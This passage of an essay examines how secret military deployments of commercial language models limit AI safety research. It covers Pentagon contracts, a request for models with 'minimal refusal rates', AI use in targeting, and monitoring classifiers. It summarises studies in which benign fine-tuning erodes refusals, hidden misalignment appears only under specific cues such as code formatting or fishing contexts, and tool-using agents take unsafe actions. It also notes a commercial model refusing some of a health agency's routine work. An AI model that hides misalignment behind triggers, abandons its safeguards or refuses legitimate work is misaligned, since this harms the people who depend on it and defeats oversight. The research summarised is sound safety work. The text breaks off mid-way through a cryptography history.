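# AI Safety Research When the Most Consequential Deployments Are Secret

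## Classified AI use by the military and what the public knows about it

The United States military runs some of the most capable AI models on classified networks, which are closed to anyone without a security clearance. Private companies supply the models, and most of them also sell similar models to the public. Most research on whether such models behave safely is public. Researchers test the public versions and publish their results, and other researchers check them for mistakes. Very few of these researchers can observe a model summarising intelligence reports or helping to pick targets in a war, where a wrong answer can kill people.

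The secrecy boundary separates the people and networks that may hold classified information from everyone else. It is partly a matter of law and partly of daily practice. How much open research can help make secret deployments safer depends on what crosses this boundary. Models, test results, accounts of failures and people with the right expertise can all cross it, though the obstacles differ for each.

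Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The industry calls the most capable general-purpose models of their time frontier models. The US Department of Defense also uses the name Department of War, which President Trump gave it by executive order in 2025. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

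### Clearances, need to know and special access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most US secrets. It sets three levels based on the harm that officials would expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A separate law covers nuclear weapons information.

A person needs both a security clearance and a "need to know" to see classified material. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that someone is trustworthy enough for a given level of classification. To establish need to know, whoever holds the particular information must decide that the person requires it for official work. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies North Korean missiles, for example, has no right to read Top Secret files on American submarines.

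Special access programmes add another barrier. The Secretary of Defense and a small number of other senior officials can create one when they think the ordinary rules are too weak to protect particular information. Each programme has its own access list and may require extra vetting, and the government does not publicly acknowledge some programmes. Intelligence agencies run a similar system of compartments for information about their sources and methods.

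These rules apply to companies that sell AI to the military as well as to soldiers. When an analyst on a Secret network types Secret information into a chatbot, the question and any log that repeats it also become Secret, and the log has to stay on networks approved for that level. Only engineers who have a clearance and need the log for their work can open it. A company can therefore lack information about how the military uses a model, even if it knows every detail of how the model was trained.

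Sometimes another company also stands between a model's maker and its users. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models spread through the Defense Department because Anthropic agreed to integrate them with software from Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. Bloomberg News later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported.

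### What alignment researchers do and what they need to observe

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. This is difficult partly because developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. They then train it further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests, which researchers call refusal. The people or programs giving feedback can reward only what they can see, so a model may learn something slightly different from what its developers meant, such as agreeing with the user when it should correct them.

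Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A team might give a model documents that contradict one another and count how often it invents a fact to reconcile them. Another might set a task with an easy way to cheat and count how often the model cheats. Such tests predict a model's behaviour in real use only to the extent that the test conditions resemble real use.

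Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, then alter a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes. Most of this work requires the model's weights, which companies usually keep private even for their public products.

Monitoring means checking a model's requests and responses while people are using it. A second program, often a smaller model called a classifier, flags those that look dangerous or outside the model's permitted uses, and people review what it flags. Monitoring can catch problems that no tester thought of, but only if someone with the right expertise is allowed to read the logs.

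All four kinds of work depend on knowing which version of a model is running and what instructions and tools it has. Researchers also need realistic examples of the requests it receives and a record of its failures, including what people did because of its wrong answers. The company that runs a public chatbot has nearly all of this information, and an outsider can collect part of it with a paid account. On a classified network, the requests and failures are secret, and the model may be a special version that outsiders have never tested.

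### From pilot contracts to eight suppliers

The present arrangement grew out of prototype contracts. Dawn noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. The following month, the Pentagon presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as its four frontier AI contractors, each with a contract worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon did not specify the missions.

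For some months, the only models on classified systems were Anthropic's, which ran through Palantir. The Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology in a pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. Talks over wider classified use collapsed early in 2026 because Anthropic wanted contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then turned to Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February.

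On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and names two kinds of network, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud computing. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and officials use Level 7 for networks that hold more sensitive material. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying each company. According to the Miami Herald, one official told reporters that some of the eight had active contracts while others had not yet signed formal ones.

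In a July letter asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the company had not yet released any AI model to the public (Warren, 2026). Outside researchers can use the public version of ChatGPT to start studying how it might behave on a secret network, but they had no public Reflection model to use in the same way.

In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work with Anthropic to other suppliers and would move the rest by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying that everything in the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Maven is Palantir's software for combining satellite images and other intelligence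 and for selecting targets. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both.

Those remarks are the clearest official confirmation that commercial language models run inside Maven. They are weak evidence about the models' quality, because Michael was a party to the dispute and cited users' preferences and speed but gave no error rates. Changing suppliers also makes reliability harder to study, because whatever the military had learned about Claude's mistakes in Maven does not automatically apply to the models that replaced it.

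### GenAI.mil is a different system

News coverage often conflates these classified deployments with GenAI.mil, an unclassified web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive information below the Confidential level (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal first offered Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The Pentagon expects people to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

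When the War Department announced the classified agreements, it said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. It gave no comparable figures for the classified networks. The GenAI.mil figures also measure only activity. One official, speaking anonymously in September, told Vincent of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil and getting far more done at home with a personal Claude subscription.

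The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms, which the Bulletin chose for their ties to recent awards. This total gives only a rough sense of scale because it covers far more than frontier models on classified networks.

### What the contract documents contain

Until September 2026, the public knew about the 2025 contracts mainly from press releases. That month, The Intercept, a US news organisation, published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the original deals with all four companies and some later amendments. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was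 still waiting for the government to release the equivalent contracts with the other companies.

The papers describe a closer relationship than the sale of software. All four agreements provide for two-way "information sharing." The Pentagon may give the companies briefings on missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets, which are sets of test questions drawn from military work. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on its AI strategy. Company engineers and policy experts take part in simulated scenarios with military staff. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI.

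The benchmark datasets may be the most interesting item for safety research because they could give a developer a legal way to test its models against realistic military tasks before delivery. However, permission to share the datasets does not prove that anyone has shared them, and the contracts do not commit the companies to publishing what they learn.

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in The Intercept. She considers the forecasts such companies have produced so far poorly supported by evidence and skewed towards risks that suit them, and wants independent assessors to do the work. Her complaint about the conflict of interest is hard to answer, but the Pentagon's reason for asking is also understandable,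 since developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

Later versions of the contracts added products and services to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. It also has a section titled "System Oversight", whose text is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence of how anyone oversees those companies' models, because their classified-network contracts were among the documents still missing.

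In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones, and that it controls a "safety stack" of protective software that includes classifiers. Cleared engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says these measures let it verify for itself that nobody uses the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If the arrangement works as described, a few alignment researchers can see some of the classified use. OpenAI has not said how many there are, which logs they may read, or what happens when they object.

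### The request for a model that rarely refuses

The clause in the released papers that drew the most attention appears in a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. The company's required deliverables included the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers the history of the clause and the denials that followed.

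OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had never agreed to such wording. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This denial is narrower because it does not address earlier contracts.

Several facts cast doubt on the explanation that the document was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. On 6 February, both sides signed a separate document in which OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days later,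 the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon produced the final text. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

The Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI concedes in its own defence. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is disputed, and the one page that might settle the question is unreadable.

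It is harder to say what the request meant in practice. Khlaaf reads "minimal refusal" as "little or no safeguards", but a milder reading is possible. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a model meant to assist with lawful targeting has to refuse less than the public one. Refusal is also only one safeguard. A model could decline almost nothing and still sit behind classifiers that block or report certain uses, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". The papers do not define the "national security problem sets" for which the Pentagon wanted these models, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is closer.

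### Use in operations

Officials have confirmed in general terms that US forces used AI in the war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video in March that AI tools sifted data in seconds and sped up work that used to take hours or days. He insisted that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not identify any system, DefenseScoop reported. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said he had met teams who used AI every day, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

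The names of the systems come mostly from anonymous sources. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* cites two people who said Anthropic's technology was in use in the war. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used it for purposes including "target identification". Michael's later remarks about moving Maven to other suppliers fit these reports. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the targeting software used a commercial language model during the war, but it does not establish what the model contributed to any particular strike.

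Cooper's assurance about human decisions has not satisfied critics. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how quickly Maven can select and reselect targets, and warns that officers who review each one may come to rely too heavily on the system. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly argued that human approval may not amount to control if the machine leaves too little time to intervene. Cooper and his critics could both be right, because an officer can approve every strike and still have no real chance to notice a bad recommendation. Judging whether officers have that chance would require knowing how long they spend on each target and how often they overrule the software. In July, Warren had asked how the Pentagon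 validates AI-generated targeting information and how it compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models.

In the most detailed account of a failure, an intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026 claiming that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces made plans to act on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials found the error shortly before troops were due to board. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026),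 a newsletter's retelling, describes the analyst using AI twice, first to draw the conclusion and then to lay it out as a standard intelligence report. The second step would matter a good deal, because readers trust the format. All of these accounts go back to the same CNN story, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that month that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and a strike on Minab, in Iran. Their letter cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) cautioned that the senators' material did not independently establish either failure. If the reports about Minab are right, the platform's data was at least partly at fault, and testing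 the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

Other military uses are still in development. According to a document described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, one team's entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest was to use OpenAI's models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. This is evidence of a prototype, but it doesn't show that the models were used in combat.

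The public knows less about other countries' military use of AI. The Associated Press reported that US technology companies quietly helped the Israeli military track targets during its wars in Gaza and Lebanon (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Civilian deaths rose sharply at the same time, which fed fears that the tools had contributed, though the timing alone cannot show that they did. In July 2026 C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, reported that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own AI systems for defence. A developer may therefore know as little about how a foreign military uses its models as about how its own government does.

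| Subject | Known from official statements or documents | Reported by the press or by unnamed sources | Unknown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Four contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million; eight companies on classified networks from May 2026 | Some of the eight had not signed formal contracts in May | Payments to each company; most of the classified-network terms |
| Move away from Anthropic | About 90% complete in September 2026, with Maven already moved | Users' preferences among models, as Michael relayed them | How the replacement models' error rates compare |
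| Refusals | The Pentagon proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI | OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract has the phrase | The final text; how often the military versions refuse |
| Oversight by developers | OpenAI describes classifiers and cleared researchers; its contract has a section on oversight | One company's agreement calls for human oversight of autonomous missions, a source told The Commercial Dispatch | The text of OpenAI's oversight section; what cleared staff can see |
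| War with Iran | Central Command used AI tools daily to process data | Claude helped to identify targets | The model's part in any particular strike |
| Failures | Senators have requested investigations | A false report about a Chinese ship; outdated data in the Minab strike | How often such errors occur and how officials catch them |

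## What safety research loses when a deployment is secret

Researchers can send a public chatbot thousands of questions, count the wrong answers and publish the questions so that others can repeat the test. They can do almost none of this with a model on a classified network, and sometimes the model's own developer can't either.

The best evidence about developers comes from a lawsuit. After its talks with Anthropic collapsed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts, including what Anthropic can see once the military has its models. In September, the other court upheld a designation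 made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The model may be a different version

Researchers normally record which version of a model they tested, because behaviour can change between releases. The military may use a version that researchers cannot buy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect some harmful activity as it happens and can intervene, while Claude Gov's monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of other frontier models tuned for the military.

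These differences affect ordinary work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Refusal rates from the commercial model would be a poor guide to those of Claude Gov or the low-refusal models that the Pentagon requested from OpenAI.

Developers often make special versions of a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on harmless data: general instructions, coding tasks, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They gave each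 of the 138 resulting models 288 harmful requests. For 84 of the models, the share of requests they helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, helped with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. After light fine-tuning on 1,600 general instructions or coding tasks, it helped with 34% to 59%. More thorough fine-tuning raised this to between 54% and 84%. Training on the mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, so the effect depended on the data.

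Cao and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. It still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in models that helped with most of the harmful ones, and the separation shrank only at the last step before the answer began. Someone who only counted refusals could not have told whether a model had stopped recognising harm or had recognised it and helped anyway, and the two faults need different repairs.

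All of these models were small, and a military model is not supposed to refuse everything on a public list of harmful requests. But the experiment shows that tests of an original model cannot replace tests of its fine-tuned version.

General tests of the fine-tuned version may not be enough either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning four small models on well-behaved examples about privacy, gender equality or safety. Misbehaviour rose mainly in tests on the same subject as the training. One Llama model misbehaved in 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy, compared with 13% after training on safety.

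Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a larger gap. Researchers had shown in 2025 that a model trained only on code with security flaws may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of such code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% for models whose training data was one-fifth flawed code.

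In another mixture, every recipe with fish contained poison and the other recipes were normal. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model fine-tuned on intelligence reports could in principle have a fault that appears only in text that looks like an intelligence report. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and public researchers have no way to check.

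### Nobody outside knows the inputs

Researchers who study a public chatbot can collect requests from volunteers or write plausible ones themselves. On classified networks the requests are secret, sometimes even from the developer. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that the monitoring software gives them. The company also told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says that it runs its own classifiers and that cleared researchers stay involved, so how much safety research loses varies by supplier.

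Outsiders also need to know what software surrounds the model, because that software adds instructions, documents and tools to each request. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four GPT models 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful. They tested each model alone and then inside five software packages for scientific work, without changing its weights. They counted a request as a failure if the model gave harmful help at least once in three tries.

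GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests when it worked alone, but on 20% and 24% inside two of the packages and 72% inside a third, DrugAgent. But on these direct requests, the STELLA package made none of the four models worse, and GPT-6-Luna, the newest, did not get worse in any package. GPT-6-Luna did become easier to trick inside all five packages when an automated attacker kept rewording the requests. An outsider who knew which model the military used, but not which software surrounded it, could not have predicted these results.

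A model may also behave differently when it can take actions than when it can only chat. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models similar requests in plain chat and with tools, such as one that starts a wire transfer, and used a program to check for forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe action when it had tools. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts used with tools mentioned them explicitly.

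The models' standing instructions also affected how often they acted unsafely. With neutral instructions, Google's Gemma took an unsafe action on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat. Adding safety reminders cut this to 3%. The same reminders cut the rate for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only from 63% to 39%. Outsiders do not know what standing instructions the military gives its models.

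### How far a clean test result carries over

A short calculation shows how much depends on the unknown requests. Its numbers are the author's illustration and do not describe any real system.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower still at higher failure rates. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.01%, or 100 failures in a million requests.

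That bound applies to requests with the same mix as the tests, but secret users may ask some kinds of question far more often. Suppose that no kind is more than *W* times as common in secret use as in the tests. Each kind contributes its share of requests times the model's failure rate on that kind, so the overall failure rate in secret use is at most *W* times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3*W*/*n*. With *W* = 50 and *n* = 30,000, it is 0.5%, or up to 5,000 failures in a million requests.

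Suppose that 2% of secret requests are of a kind that the tests never included. No value of *W* covers them, because any multiple of zero is zero. The model could fail on every one of them, adding 20,000 failures per million requests, and the 30,000 tests would still have found no failures. The public does not know what share of secret requests is of an untested kind. It could be as high as 100%, so the public has no upper bound on the failure rate.

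The bound also no longer holds once the model is retrained, even if the requests stay the same. The 30,000 tests measured the old model, and the new one may have a different failure rate on every kind of question. Llama's jump from 0.7% to more than a third came from training on just 1,600 harmless examples.

The calculation also assumes that the model fails as often on a given kind of question in secret use as it does in the tests. If researchers define the kinds broadly, for example as "summarising a report", *W* will be small but this assumption will be doubtful. Narrower definitions make the assumption safer, but they also raise *W* and make it more likely that the tests missed some kinds entirely.

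### Failures go unreported

When a public chatbot makes a strange mistake, users post it online and researchers try to reproduce it. They can check whether other models make the same mistake and whether the next release fixes it. But people who see a model fail on a classified network cannot legally post the prompt. The public learned about the false report on a Chinese ship because anonymous sources spoke to CNN. Without the analyst's prompts and the intelligence behind them, no outside researcher can test whether another model would have made the same error.

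Lawmakers may also be badly informed. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who argues that members of Congress will not necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether AI helped produce an important intelligence report. Without that information, they may not know which incidents to investigate.

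Leaks also give a distorted sample of failures, because those that reach the press tend to be dramatic. A model that regularly gets small details wrong in routine summaries may never make the news. Users can miss failures as well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Military units may not notice such an error if they trust the system and never tested it there.

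### Nobody can replicate the results

Public researchers regularly correct one another by repeating experiments. The 2025 study of flawed code found no broad misbehaviour in models trained on requests for the code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues, including the earlier study's first author, returned to the same data and made the test questions resemble the training requests. They found significant misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 that the earlier tests had missed.

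Gupta and colleagues retested another well-known finding, that a single pattern of internal activity controls whether a model refuses. If that finding holds, removing the pattern should reduce refusals. It did in three of their five models, though only weakly in two of those three, and refusals increased in the other two models.

Repeating an experiment is useful even when the first team made no mistake. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random choices in training. The three results typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. An agency that fine-tunes a model once and tests it carefully will know how that copy behaves, but fine-tuning again in the same way may produce a noticeably different model.

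Cao and colleagues published their code, request lists and results for each model, so anyone can look for errors. Outsiders cannot check a secret evaluation this way because they have neither the model nor the questions. One agency could still repeat another's tests, but the public cannot tell whether this happens.

### Researchers do not learn which problems matter

Researchers choose problems partly by looking at what goes wrong. If most serious errors on classified networks come from models inventing facts, work on factual accuracy should help. If they come from old map data, as press reports suggest for the strike on Minab, a more truthful language model would make little difference. If they come from hurried officers approving whatever the software recommends, the problem is as much for psychologists as for computer scientists. Public researchers have to divide their effort among these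 problems without knowing how common each one is.

Simmons-Elder and colleagues found that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat, and that discussions of how to govern military AI have largely left them out. The AI Now Institute argues that evaluators can only judge military AI systems for particular uses. It complains that secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing how companies build the models and how soldiers use them.

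Some of this information might be safe to publish. For example, a count of errors by type would reveal much less than the prompts that caused the errors. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that in November 2026 experts urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done.

### The double black box

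Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks applies the term to national security decisions as well as to AI. Classification hides these decisions from the public, Congress has few staff with the expertise to examine them, and courts mostly defer to the president. When officials make these decisions using an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, they put a second black box inside the first.

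Secrecy and the opacity of a model's reasoning each make the other harder to overcome. An inspector who doubts a secret decision can normally ask officials for their reasons, but officials who followed a model's recommendation may not know why the model made it. Researchers can normally study a model they cannot explain by testing it many times and looking for patterns in its errors, but secrecy keeps the model and its real inputs away from them. Deeks expects it to become harder to tell whether an action was lawful, whether it was the best option and who is to blame if it went wrong. She does not assume bad faith, but she worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with different goals could correct.

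The Anthropic case shows how secrecy can leave each side with only part of the knowledge. The Pentagon can see uses hidden from Anthropic, but Emil Michael warned in a memo that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. That concession helped Anthropic's case, but it also implies that the Pentagon has the same difficulty with other suppliers' models.

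Deeks's thesis is more convincing about why a model gives its answers than about how accurate they are. An agency can measure how often a model is wrong without understanding why, as long as it later learns the right answers. People with access to the secrets can therefore overcome much of the model's opacity by testing it.

### How much internal testing can replace

There is a reasonable case that these insiders need little help from public researchers. Classified users are trained professionals, they use AI for fewer kinds of tasks than the public does, and the government's testers know things that no outsider can. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate every new Claude model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic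 neither runs nor supervises these tests. A deployed model also does not change by itself, so a test result stays valid until the model is replaced, as long as the requests stay similar.

The earlier calculation shows how large this advantage could be. Testers who draw a random sample of real requests have *W* = 1, so they need only 600 clean tests to reach the 0.5% bound that took outsiders 30,000. A narrow set of tasks helps these testers further because they have fewer kinds of question to cover, but it can raise *W* for outsiders. If half of all secret requests belong to a kind that makes up 1% of public tests, *W* is at least 50.

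It is less clear that the tasks are narrow. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which together cover many kinds of requests. The unclassified portal GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), though use on classified networks may be more selective.

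In November the Pentagon made AI a required part of training for its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). Training probably helps users catch some errors, but the false report about the Chinese ship came from a professional analyst.

Internal testers can find out which version is running and what users ask it, which makes up for the first two losses, at least for the people inside. Testing can also help with unreported failures if users tell the testers about mistakes and someone keeps a record, though the public does not know whether either happens routinely. How much testing helps also depends on what the testers look for. The security testing of ChatGPT that Tucker reported, for example, may have focused on break-ins and leaks and not checked for bad summaries.

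Internal testing helps much less with replication. The Pentagon's testers work for the organisation that wants to use the model, and outsiders cannot check their questions or scoring. If these testers made a mistake like the one in the 2025 study of flawed code, another team with access would have to find it. Their results also cannot guide public research unless the Pentagon releases them. The testers may know of a serious fault that university researchers could help to fix, but those researchers would have no reason to start work on it.

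## How far apart secret and open cryptography were

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes that keep messages private. Government agencies have long worked on it in secret, and from the 1970s universities and companies built up a large body of open research. Several times both sides made the same discovery. When the secret side later admitted to its work, outsiders could compare the dates and measure how far ahead it had been, but no comparable record exists for AI safety.

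### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which controls how messages are scrambled. Armies had to produce, deliver and guard enormous numbers of keys. James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked on this problem in the 1960s. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he and his colleagues thought a shared secret was unavoidable, because without one an eavesdropper would know as much as the recipient.

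A Bell Telephone report from 1944 changed James Ellis's mind. It described a phone system in which the recipient adds noise to the line while the other person speaks. An eavesdropper hears the speech buried in noise, but the recipient knows the noise and can subtract it. The two people don't need a shared key because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work the same way. His proof uses three huge public look-up tables. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry found there. The recipient then uses the secret number to find the message in the third table. An eavesdropper has the tables and both transmissions but would have to search the tables backwards, which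 is hopeless if they are large and irregular enough. The tables would be far too big to build, so GCHQ still needed a calculation that could replace them.

Clifford Cocks, also at GCHQ, found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends only their product, *N*. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 11, *N* is 33, and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient decodes it using the number 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, which is *Q* − 1. Raising 13 to the 7th power and dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 7, the original message. (Messages larger than 11 require the same step with the other prime.) Anyone who can split *N* into its primes can also decode the message, so the method is safe only while splitting very large numbers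 remains impractical.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. One person secretly picks 3, raises 5 to the 3rd power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The other secretly picks 4, raises 5 to the 4th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is also 4. The first person then raises the 4 they received to the 3rd power, the second raises 10 to the 4th, and both get a remainder of 18 when they divide by 23. An eavesdropper sees only the 10 and the 4, and with very large numbers it is hard to work back to the secret powers.

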